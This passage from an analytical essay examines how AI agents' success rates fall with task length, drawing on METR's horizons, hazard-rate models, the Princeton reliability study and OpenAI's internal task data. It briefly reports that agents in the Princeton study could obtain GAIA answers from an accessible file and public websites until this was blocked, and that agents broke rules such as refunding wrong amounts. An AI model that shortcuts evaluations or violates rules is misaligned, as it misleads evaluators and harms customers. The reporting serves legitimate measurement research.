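Applying the same error rate to every token can also be much too pessimistic, because many tokens hardly matter. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites a measurement that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on something much earlier in it, and calls these key tokens. The other tokens complete a phrase or follow the grammar, and a poor choice among them rarely makes an answer wrong. If a 1,000-token answer has 90 key tokens with an error rate of 1% each, and the rest are harmless, the chance that the answer is right is 0.99^90, or about 40%. Applying the 1% to all 1,000 tokens would give 0.004%.

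If key tokens always make up 9% of the text, as in that example, the chance of success still falls exponentially with length, but 11 times more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues get a gentler curve by assuming that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing, because even a book-length argument depends on a limited number of decisions. They acknowledge that they haven't fitted this model to data. Their assumption is more plausible for an essay than for a long piece of software, where each new part brings new decisions.

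The ability to fix mistakes matters more for agents. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine out of ten. Its rate of unfixed mistakes is 0.1%, so it can do tasks ten times as long as an agent that fixes nothing, with the same chance of success. If it learns to catch 19 out of 20, that length doubles, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. METR examined failed runs and found that newer agents were far less likely to keep repeating an action that didn't work, which suggests that some of the measured growth in task length came from fixing more mistakes.

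If an agent corrects enough of its errors, its chance of success may level off as tasks get longer instead of falling to zero. Miranda describes a model in which the agent is either on track or off track, and has some chance at each step of moving from one to the other. Suppose it has a 1% chance per step of going off track and, once off track, a 10% chance per step of getting back. Over a long task, its chance of finishing on track levels off at 10/11, or about 91%. Miranda proposes testing this model against LeCun's formula on real systems, but gives no results. The 91% also covers only where the agent ends up, not any damage it did while off track, such as deleting a customer database.

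Errors are easiest to repair when a reliable checker can catch them. If an agent gets each step right only half the time, but a program rejects every wrong attempt and the agent can try 20 times, it fails at a step only when all 20 attempts are wrong. If the attempts are independent, that happens about once in a million steps. Even if each of the 17 million lines in the Riemann proof had only a one-in-a-million chance of an uncorrected error, the probability of a flawless proof would have been about one in 24 million. The proof didn't depend on those odds because Lean rejected the faulty lines. Repeated attempts help much less when the model doesn't know how to do a step, since it may fail in the same way every time.

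### A half-life for AI agents

LeCun's formula counts steps, while METR measures tasks by the time they take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, connects the two. He borrows the idea of a hazard rate from the statistics of survival, where it means the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. His proposal is that an agent's hazard rate is roughly constant for each minute of human working time in a task. Its chance of success then decays like a radioactive substance:

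P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time the task takes a person and h is the 50% horizon, which is now also the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which is below the 50% needed for a two-day horizon.

Ord's explanation is that a long task has many parts, and failing any one of them means failing the task. If so, agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. The parts don't have to be equal in length or difficulty. An hour of work carries the same risk whether it is one part or six ten-minute parts.

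He plotted his curve against METR's data for six agents and found that it fitted about as well overall as METR's own curve, better for some agents and worse for others. His curve has only one adjustable number, the half-life, whereas METR's also has the steepness b. He hadn't run a formal comparison and presented the idea as suggestive.

If h is the 50% horizon, the model predicts that the horizon at success rate q is h × ln(q)/ln(0.5). Using METR's original doubling time of seven months, Ord calculated how long the horizon at each higher success rate would take to reach a length that the 50% horizon had already reached. The last column uses a doubling time of four months instead.

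| Success rate | Horizon, compared with the 50% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 7 months | Delay if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 11 months | 7 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 19 months | 11 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 3.6 years | 2 years |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

After that, each additional nine (99.99%, 99.999% and so on) divides the horizon by ten. Making up for that takes another 3.3 doublings, or just under two years at the slower pace and 13 months at the faster one.

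Skeptics can point to these predictions as evidence that an agent may be years away from doing reliably what it already does half the time. Forecasters can answer that halving the hazard rate doubles every horizon, so the strict horizons grow as fast as the lenient one. METR found that its 50% and 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, which supports the forecasters on this point.

People's success rates seem to fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate predicts. The professionals in METR's study succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard rate, they should have succeeded at about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, which are eight half-lives long, but they managed more than 20%. One possible reason is that people are better at noticing and correcting their own mistakes, which would be a real weakness in current agents. But Ord also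 points out that METR pooled many people of different ability. A mixture of strong and weak workers produces a slower decline even if each person's hazard rate is constant, because the strong workers account for most of the successes on long tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same effect in the agents' results.

### How long is the 99% horizon?

Employers probably care more about the length of task an agent can do with 99% reliability than about anything on METR's chart. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours (METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview), we can estimate that length using either Ord's constant hazard rate or METR's fitted curve with b = 0.85, the value that matches the 50% and 80% horizons METR published.

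If the hazard rate is constant, the 99% horizon is 960 minutes × ln(0.99)/ln(0.5), or about 14 minutes. On the fitted curve, success is 99% when (t/h)^b = 1/99, which gives a horizon of 960 minutes × 99^(−1/0.85), or about 4 minutes.

| Success rate | Constant hazard rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 h 09 min | 3 h 06 min |
| 90% | 2 h 26 min | 1 h 12 min |
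| 99% | 14 min | 4 min |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 17 seconds |

Everything below the 80% row is extrapolation, and no data reach 99%. An agent's rare failures on short tasks may also have different causes from its common failures on long ones. So neither the 4-minute nor the 14-minute estimate is very reliable, although both models give a figure in minutes rather than hours.

These short 99% horizons are easy to overinterpret. The 99% is the success rate for a single unsupervised attempt with no checking afterwards, and METR's own professionals completed only about half of the longer tasks they tried. If the horizons keep doubling at the recent pace, as the trend forecasters assume, they will double six times in two years, which would lengthen 14 minutes to 15 hours and 4 minutes to about four and a half hours. The choice of curve also matters, because on the fitted curve the 99% horizon lags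 behind the 50% horizon by nearly eight doublings rather than six.

### Why success rates flatten while task length keeps growing

A success rate can't exceed 100%, but the length of a task has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this difference between bounded and unbounded measures matters by imagining two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks the agent's code every few hours and wants each batch to be right. The other wants to hand over the longest task the agent can do with a tolerable risk of failure. As the agent improves, the first engineer will eventually stop noticing the improvement, while the second can keep handing over longer tasks.

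The table below follows one improving agent, with a constant hazard rate, as its 50% horizon doubles.

| 50% horizon | Success on a 1-hour task | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 92% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 96% | 71% |
| 32 hours | 98% | 84% |
| 64 hours | 99% | 92% |

The horizon in the left column doubles every time, but somebody who tests the agent on one-hour tasks sees gains of 21 points, then 13, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and could reasonably report that progress is slowing to a halt. On eight-hour tasks, the score barely changes at first and then rises sharply. A flattening benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and a sudden jump on a hard benchmark is weak evidence of a breakthrough.

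The right measure depends on what the AI is used for. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of chess engines, which keep getting stronger against each other. A cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion, so the extra strength is worthless to anyone who only wants to beat people. Answering routine customer questions may be similar, with little to gain once nearly all the answers are right. Running a month-long software project is different, because its value comes from its length.

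The horizon has no upper bound, but it grows only as long as the error rate falls. This makes it better than a benchmark for detecting the error floor skeptics propose. If agents could never get below a 1% failure rate on one-hour tasks, a benchmark of such tasks would stop at 99% and look like any other benchmark that had become too easy. The horizon would stop at 69 hours, a conspicuous break from its straight-line trend. However, METR's scale is unreliable above 16 hours, so a ceiling at 69 hours could currently go unnoticed.

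### Larger training runs can't explain the pace

If errors and task length are linked in this way, we can ask what has been reducing the errors. Fogelson and colleagues calculate what larger training runs would do alone. According to the scaling laws, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls as a power of the computing power used to train it. Leaving out the part of the loss that no model could avoid,

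L = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, and A and α are constants. The chance of producing a given token correctly is about e^(−L) (here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the error rate). If a task needs T tokens, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is e^(−LT), so for small values the error rate is about L × T. Halving the error rate therefore means halving the loss, and that takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. With published estimates of α, this comes to roughly 90 times.

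Training compute for leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year. Even at the faster rate, the 90-fold increase needed to double the time horizon through larger training runs alone would take about 2.8 years. The horizon has been doubling about every four months. To match that pace through scale alone, companies would need to multiply their training compute by 90 three times a year, an annual increase of about 729,000-fold.

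Better algorithms close only part of the gap. If they multiply the value of each unit of compute by three to ten every year, the error rate halves every 14 to 20 months, which is still more than three times too slow. The earlier estimate, based on Epoch's data, was that compute and algorithms together can account for the whole rise in the ECI. The results differ because that estimate used the observed relation between compute and test scores, in which doubling the compute comes with nearly a doubling of the time horizon. That relation includes everything else developers were doing to their larger models at the same time, whereas the factor of 90 is the theory's prediction if developers change only the size of the training run.

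The theory is also too simple, which helps explain the discrepancy. Loss is an average over all tokens, including unimportant ones. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that a model's loss on key tokens predicts its performance on practical tasks almost perfectly, while its loss on the other 91% barely predicts it. Reinforcement learning also trains models directly to get the final answer right, and reasoning, tools and tests let a model fix mistakes it would once have left in place. In the running-total experiment, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add even a handful of numbers in one go, but R1, the reasoning version, could add more than 100.

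Skeptics are therefore right that scale alone would improve reliability very slowly. But the recent trend depends at least as much on methods that help models avoid or fix consequential errors as on scale. Those methods have a short history, so there is less basis for extrapolating from them than from the scaling laws.

### The march of nines

Karpathy drew a rule of thumb about reliability from his experience with self-driving cars. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Getting to 99% takes as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%. After an almost perfect ride in a Waymo car around 2014, Karpathy thought the technology was very close. He estimates that the team at Tesla got through two or three nines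 in his five years there, with more still to go.

He meant this as a warning against being impressed by demonstrations, and skeptics often use it that way. But the rule also describes an exponential trend. If each unit of work divides the error rate by ten, then under a constant hazard rate it also multiplies the horizon by ten. A trend forecaster would agree, and add only that the work gets done at a steady pace.

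Researchers disagree about how long it takes to gain each nine of reliability. Karpathy recalled Tesla gaining two or three in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. METR's original trend implies a similar pace of one every 23 months, and its more recent trend implies one every 13 months. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that larger training runs alone would take more than nine years to add each nine. The comparison with Tesla is loose, because Karpathy was giving a rough impression and METR's tasks are very different from driving.

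Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide from the start. Karpathy wasn't fully convinced, because he thought the models still had many gaps and that serious software resembles driving, since one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. His rule that each nine takes constant work may also not hold. The errors that remain after several nines are rare and varied, so each fix may remove fewer of them, and engineers may wait longer to see each one. If later nines take more work, the horizon will keep growing only if the effort, or the help from AI, grows too.

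## Whether an agent that succeeds once succeeds again

Two agents with the same 50% success rate can differ greatly in how reliably they repeat a success. Suppose both attempt the same ten tasks. The erratic agent has an even chance of completing each task on every attempt, while the consistent agent always completes the same five and always fails the other five. After one run of each task, both have about five successes, so a benchmark would rank them as equals. After a second run, the consistent agent has succeeded both times on five tasks, but the erratic agent has done so on only 2.5 on average, because it fails the second attempt on half of the tasks it completed the first time.

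Researchers describe this difference with two measures. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a single task with success rate p and independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

A benchmark's score is the average of these over its tasks. The table adds a third agent, which succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half.

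| Agent | One run | pass@4 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | 50% | 94% | 25% | 6% |
| Partly consistent | 50% | 67% | 41% | 33% |
| Consistent | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each value in the pass^2 column equals the square of the average success rate plus the variance of the success rate across tasks. For the partly consistent agent, that is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41. Running every task twice therefore shows how much that agent's success rate varies across tasks, which running each task once can't.

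An agent that scores 80% on a benchmark could succeed four times in a row on the same task anywhere from 41% to 80% of the time, averaged across the benchmark. The figure is 41%, or 0.8^4, if every task is equally hard for the agent, and higher if some tasks are harder than others.

### What retries and voting can fix

Random failures are easy to fix by retrying when a program can check the result. The erratic agent completes 94% of tasks if it gets four tries at each, but the consistent agent does no better with more tries.

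Without a checker, a company can run the agent several times and take the majority answer. This makes the agent more consistent, including on questions it usually gets wrong. If an agent answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the majority of five attempts will be right 84% of the time. On a question it gets right only 30% of the time, the same vote lowers the success rate to 16%.

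A company can give the tasks that an agent consistently fails to a person, and one trial of each task is enough to show which five the consistent agent can do. But a new task is rarely identical to one already tried, so this works only if people or the agent can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail. Otherwise, the work of checking everything may cancel the gain.

Which kind of failure is worse depends on the work. A mathematician who checks proofs with Lean would prefer the erratic agent, while a company that sends an agent's emails to customers without review would prefer the consistent one.

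### How often repeated runs agree

METR runs each agent several times on each task, so its data can show which kind of failure is more common. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the runs by agent and task and found that in 83% of the groups, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would be about 60% if the runs were independent and an agent's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person.

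The expected figure is already high because METR's tasks range from seconds to many hours, so many are far too easy or far too hard for any given AI. The unanimity beyond that figure means that an agent's success depends on much besides task length. Among tasks that take a person an hour, a given agent nearly always completes some and nearly always fails others.

Merlet Echavarría used the same data to work out how much shorter the 50% horizon gets if the agent has to succeed four times out of four. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the result, averaged over models, as 2.33 times shorter on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times shorter on the newer suite.

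We can compare that with two extremes. If an agent were perfectly consistent, requiring four successes in four runs wouldn't shrink its horizon at all. If it found all tasks of the same length equally hard, it would have a 50% chance of succeeding in all four runs when its chance in a single run was 84%. On METR's fitted curve, with the steepness of 0.85 that matches Claude Mythos Preview, the single-run success rate reaches 84% at about one seventh of the ordinary horizon, so the horizon would shrink by a factor of about seven. The measured ratio is well below seven, so a good part of the failure in METR's data is systematic.

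Merlet Echavarría is right to treat the ratio as a gap in reliability, but trend forecasters can fairly reply that the gap is small by their standards. A factor of 2.3 to 2.4 is about one and a quarter doublings, or five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

Other benchmarks give less uniform results. Arachne's *AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay by a skeptic, collects recent scores from tests of realistic work. On the banking version of τ-bench, which simulates customer support, GPT-5.5 completed about 37% of tasks in a single run and about 21% in all four runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% in all four. On TaxBench, a test built from real clients' tax questions, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on single runs and 29% on all five. An agent that failed at random would get the same 29%, since 0.78^5 is about 0.29. Either failures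 on tax questions are unusually random, or someone calculated the 29% from the single-run score instead of counting repeated successes.

Consistency may also depend on task length. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report in *Beyond pass@1* that the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently over many attempts widens as tasks get longer.

Arachne also points out that none of the benchmarks behind the Epoch Capabilities Index reports pass^k, and that the index takes each model's highest score on each benchmark. A rise in the index therefore shows that models succeed more often under favorable conditions, but it does not measure how repeatable those successes are.

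### Princeton's four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, is the most thorough attempt to measure reliability separately from average success. It draws on engineering practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics in total.

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, by a similar route and at a similar cost.
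- Robustness is whether it copes with failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often it breaks rules, and how much harm that does.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests from a simulated airline's customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the other 24.

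Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made 20% of tool calls fail at random, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. An older model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agents had broken any rules.

The researchers scored the consistency of results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent scores 1 if all five runs agree, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. In an earlier version of the study, a mistake in this formula gave any disagreement a score of zero. The researchers also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they could access and from public websites. They corrected the formula and blocked these routes before publishing the final version.

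The main finding held up. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steeply, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

Some dimensions improved much more than others. Most agents already handled broken tools and changed formats well. They had more trouble with reworded instructions, keeping between 76% and 96% of their accuracy, which is surprising for systems that are expected to handle language well. On safety, the least accurate agent broke a rule in 33% of tasks, while the four most accurate did so in between 1% and 6%. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

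The results on predictability are the most worrying, because people need to foresee systematic failures to avoid them. Newer models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence, they are right closer to 80% of the time. But an agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and completes 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help users decide which results to check.

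A separate metric, discrimination, measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so random ratings would score 0.5. The best score on the leaderboard was 0.75. The most accurate agent scored 0.54, slightly below the least accurate agent's 0.57. On GAIA, discrimination hasn't improved noticeably and has worsened in some of the newest models.

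### How much two benchmarks can show

Skeptics cite the Princeton study as evidence that reliability lags behind capability, and Arachne, who relies on it heavily, concedes that it covers only two benchmarks. That is enough to show that accuracy can rise without reliability keeping up, but not to establish how large the lag is in general, especially since the results differed between the two. One benchmark has only 26 tasks, and the researchers tried just one way of connecting models to each. The study also predates the strongest models of late 2026.

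A bigger problem is that the reliability score and the success rate aren't on comparable scales. Several agents started with nearly the maximum robustness score, so that part of the reliability score could hardly rise. Two thirds of the consistency score depends on whether an agent takes the same route and uses the same resources each time, which matters to an auditor but not to a customer who only wants the right refund. The most accurate agent succeeds 80% of the time and has an overall consistency score of 0.77, while an agent that succeeds 28% of the time scores 0.76.

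An agent that always fails gets a perfect score for consistency of results, so this score should fall as agents improve from hopeless to mediocre, then rise as they improve further. The leaderboard shows this pattern. Its data can also be used to estimate a more useful measure, the chance that an agent that has completed a task once will complete it again.

| Success on one run | Consistency of results | Overall reliability | Estimated chance that a success repeats |
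|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 63% |
| 28% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 65% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.80 | 72% |
| 62% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 71% | 0.71 | 0.84 | 87% |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 94% |

The last column is calculated from the first two. Since (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), a consistency of 0.85 means that p(1 − p) averages 0.15/4, or 0.0375. Using only five runs underestimates this average by a fifth, so the corrected figure is 0.047. Subtracting this from the success rate of 0.80 gives a pass^2 of about 0.75, and 0.75 divided by 0.80 is 94%. These estimates are rough, but they are far from what we would see if every task were equally hard for an agent, when the last column would match the first.

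By this measure, repeatability improves considerably as agents become more accurate. The most accurate agent also repeats its failures about 77% of the time, so one retry would fix only about a quarter of its failed tasks. Its remaining errors are mostly systematic, and its confidence ratings barely help identify them.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability ensures reliability only when accuracy is close to 100%, and that two agents with equal accuracy can still fail in very different ways. The objection they are answering, that a capable enough agent will be reliable anyway, seems at least half right for consistency of results. It is wrong so far for discrimination, because the most accurate agent had one of the lowest scores.

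### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Repeated runs also bear on a question about long tasks. In his original half-life model, Ord assumed that an agent's hazard rate stays constant through a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with a slightly more flexible curve from survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

Here h is again the 50% horizon, and κ describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

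Hamilton compared this to a puzzle about cancer called Peto's paradox. Large, long-lived animals have more cells, and more years in which one could turn cancerous, yet they don't die of cancer young, probably because they have evolved better ways of correcting errors. Hamilton asked whether larger AI models would suppress their errors in a similar way, becoming less likely to fail the longer they work.

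In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up his own hypothesis of a constant hazard because of this result. With κ at 0.7 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is just over two minutes, compared with 14 minutes under a constant hazard, a difference skeptics would welcome. Forecasters would welcome the higher success rate on long tasks. The agent completes about 5% of tasks eight times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 0.4% under a constant hazard.

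Zhao shows that the curves don't support the claim about hazard, even if they fit well, because they record how success varies across different tasks of different lengths. Nobody has observed the same task at several lengths. Ord noted in his first paper that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard seem to fall even if it is constant within every task.

Suppose that half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that an agent has a half-life of 16 hours on the easy ones and one hour on the hard ones.

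| Time the task takes a person | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | Apparent risk per extra hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 0.002% | 25% | 4% |

The last column shows the risk one would infer from the averages alone. It falls from 27% to 4%, although the agent never becomes less likely to fail as it works. Hard tasks account for most of the drop in success at short lengths. By eight hours the agent fails nearly all of them, so the rest of the curve reflects only the easy ones.

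Zhao proves that if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, METR's curve is compatible with a constant hazard in every task, and also with a rising one. METR's figures for Mythos Preview meet that condition, since its 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied difficulty, the Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which looks like a steeper decline in hazard than Hamilton found for leading models.

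### What a second run adds

In the two-kind example, the chance of completing a four-hour task twice in a row is the average of 0.84² and 0.06², or about 36%. This equals the chance of completing an eight-hour task once, because with a constant hazard, doing four hours of work twice always carries the same risk as doing eight hours once.

If the hazard rises during a task, an agent is more likely to fail in the second half of an eight-hour task than in a new four-hour task. Succeeding twice in a row at a task is then as likely as succeeding once at a task less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the longer task is more than twice as long. Zhao therefore measures the distance between the curve for one success and the curve for two.

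In METR's data, that distance gave no sign of a falling hazard for any model, and it suggested a rising one for the five leading models in the original release. Two successes by GPT-5 were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.2 times as long. Merlet Echavarría's ratio also suggests a rising hazard. A constant hazard would make the horizon for four successes four times shorter, but it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

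A rising hazard would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes can lead to more mistakes. But Zhao's conclusion depends on several assumptions that METR's data can't confirm.

The analysis assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If several runs failed because of the same server fault, their results would match more often, and the hazard would wrongly appear to rise. Zhao checked for this by comparing runs started at different times, which removes some of the problem. The analysis also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length and that the type of curve METR uses describes the averages correctly.

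The hardest assumption to defend is that a long task behaves like a short one that goes on for longer. Without it, the same numbers could mean only that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. The results also depend on how METR obtained its human completion times. In the newer release, nine of the ten leading models appeared to have a rising hazard, but none did when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people.

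The point about mixtures follows from well-established mathematics, and anyone can check it with a table like the one above. The evidence for a rising hazard is much weaker. It comes from a new preprint by a single author, who relied on AI assistants for much of the derivation and code. Zhao suggests a better experiment, in which agents would repeatedly attempt the same task cut off at several lengths, and researchers would sometimes insert errors to see whether the agents recover.

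### A typical task and a random one

Differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length also change what an 80% horizon means. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalyzed METR's data with a model that allows for these differences. According to Zhao, the resulting 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty or the average over all tasks of that length.

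The factor is so large because an agent can't average 80% success if it often fails hard tasks. In the two-kind example, where half the tasks are easy, the agent's 80% horizon is about five hours on easy tasks and 19 minutes on hard ones. For a task drawn at random, it is 40 minutes, much closer to the figure for hard tasks. The 50% horizon is less sensitive to hard tasks, because an agent can reach 50% by doing well on the easy half and failing most of the rest.

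An employer who can tell the two kinds of task apart could give the agent easy five-hour tasks and still expect 80% of them to succeed, while one who can't would have to limit tasks to 40 minutes for the same success rate. Experience with similar work may help employers tell them apart, but judging by the Princeton results, asking the agent how confident it is would often be little better than guessing.

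## How agents do on real work inside companies

Companies that build AI agents also use them heavily, and since September 2026 OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often agents succeed at the work their own staff delegate. These figures avoid one of the main complaints about benchmarks, that tasks are chosen because a program can score them. But the task lengths are estimates, not measurements of how long people took, and at OpenAI an AI system judged the results.

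### How OpenAI estimated success

For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, an AI agent classified tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, chiefly OpenAI's own Codex, and looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long they would take a person. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. "Researcher" meant anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

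A November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, extends the figures to October and estimates how often agents completed tasks on their own.

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, agents' success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones, but they still failed at more than half of the tasks in each group.

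Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably makes the agents look better than they are. Lee points out that tasks in a real workplace are often tied to other tasks, that goals change while people work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job is any good. A classifier would struggle to find a clear outcome for such tasks, so the table mostly covers work that is easier to judge. The omission affects the agents' measured performance in a given month more than its growth between March and October, unless the share of unclear tasks changed a lot over that period.

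Agents that can't finish a task alone can also be useful with human help. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. If that ratio applied in March, when agents completed 13% alone, their success rate with help allowed would be more than 26%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI updated its methodology between the two reports.

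### Monitoring is easier than building

Success varied more by the kind of task than by its length. The first, third and last rows below come from OpenAI, and the other two come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, a Russian account of the same study.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
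| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The figures vary less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, all between August and October.

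Some of the spread may come from task length, since answering a question usually takes less time than rewriting a serving system. But agents failed three times out of four on the inference code in the bottom row, even though engineers can test such code for both speed and correctness. That counts against the view that agents do well wherever a program can check the result. A more likely explanation is that this code sits inside a large system with many unwritten constraints. Agents also did worse at fixing METR's own software than its maintainers' working times would predict.

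### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the company figures discredit the forecasts. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, he estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes. He got this number by raising OpenAI's reported figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests from researchers and for errors in the agents' tools. His figure for Google is about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show a growth rate.

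He compares these lengths with estimates based on benchmarks. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters have used this rule to estimate horizons for newer models from their ECI scores. The resulting estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI, or 33 times the real task length there, and roughly six hours for Google, or 41 times the real length.

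Neither of those is a measurement. The longest 80% horizon METR had published by the spring was about three hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. The comparison mixes companies and dates, but it suggests that much of the 33 and the 41 comes from extrapolating beyond the benchmark.

Naam also criticizes *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which agents would by now be doing tasks that take people months. He estimates that it overstates the length of tasks agents can do by more than 100-fold. He accepts that exponential growth can close such gaps quickly, since a factor of 100 is only about seven doublings, but he argues that the real task length is growing much too slowly for that. At 80% success, he says, it grew far more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation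 of METR's chart predicts.

Naam argues that agents' results on benchmark tasks don't show how well they do real work. He doesn't dispute that agents are improving or that METR measured its own tasks correctly.

### People who know the code

METR timed people who were new to the code, and Naam acknowledges that someone who knows it could be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten reduces the gap from 33 to about 3 at OpenAI and from 41 to about 4 at Google. METR found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as maintainers, and dividing by those figures instead would leave a gap of two to eight.

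| Correction for unfamiliar code | Remaining gap at OpenAI | Remaining gap at Google |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 times | 41 times |
| 5 times | 7 times | 8 times |
| 10 times | 3 times | 4 times |
| 18 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Naam correctly replies that the gaps are far more than tenfold. But the factor of three or four that remains after a tenfold correction amounts to only seven or eight months of progress at a doubling every four months, compared with about 20 months for the uncorrected gap. The remaining factor is also close to Redwood Research's estimate that agents' 50% horizon is two or three times shorter on AI companies' internal work than on METR's suite.

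The size of this correction depends on whose working time OpenAI estimated. The September report refers only to the time "a human" would take. The correction applies in full if OpenAI meant a researcher who knows the system. If it meant a capable newcomer, METR's tasks and OpenAI's are already on the same scale, and Naam's larger figures need no correction. OpenAI could settle this by timing some of its own staff on a sample of the tasks.

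### Harder requests, or easier ones

OpenAI warns that its agents' success rates partly reflect changes in the mix of tasks staff delegate as models improve. If staff delegate harder tasks, the success rates understate the agents' progress.

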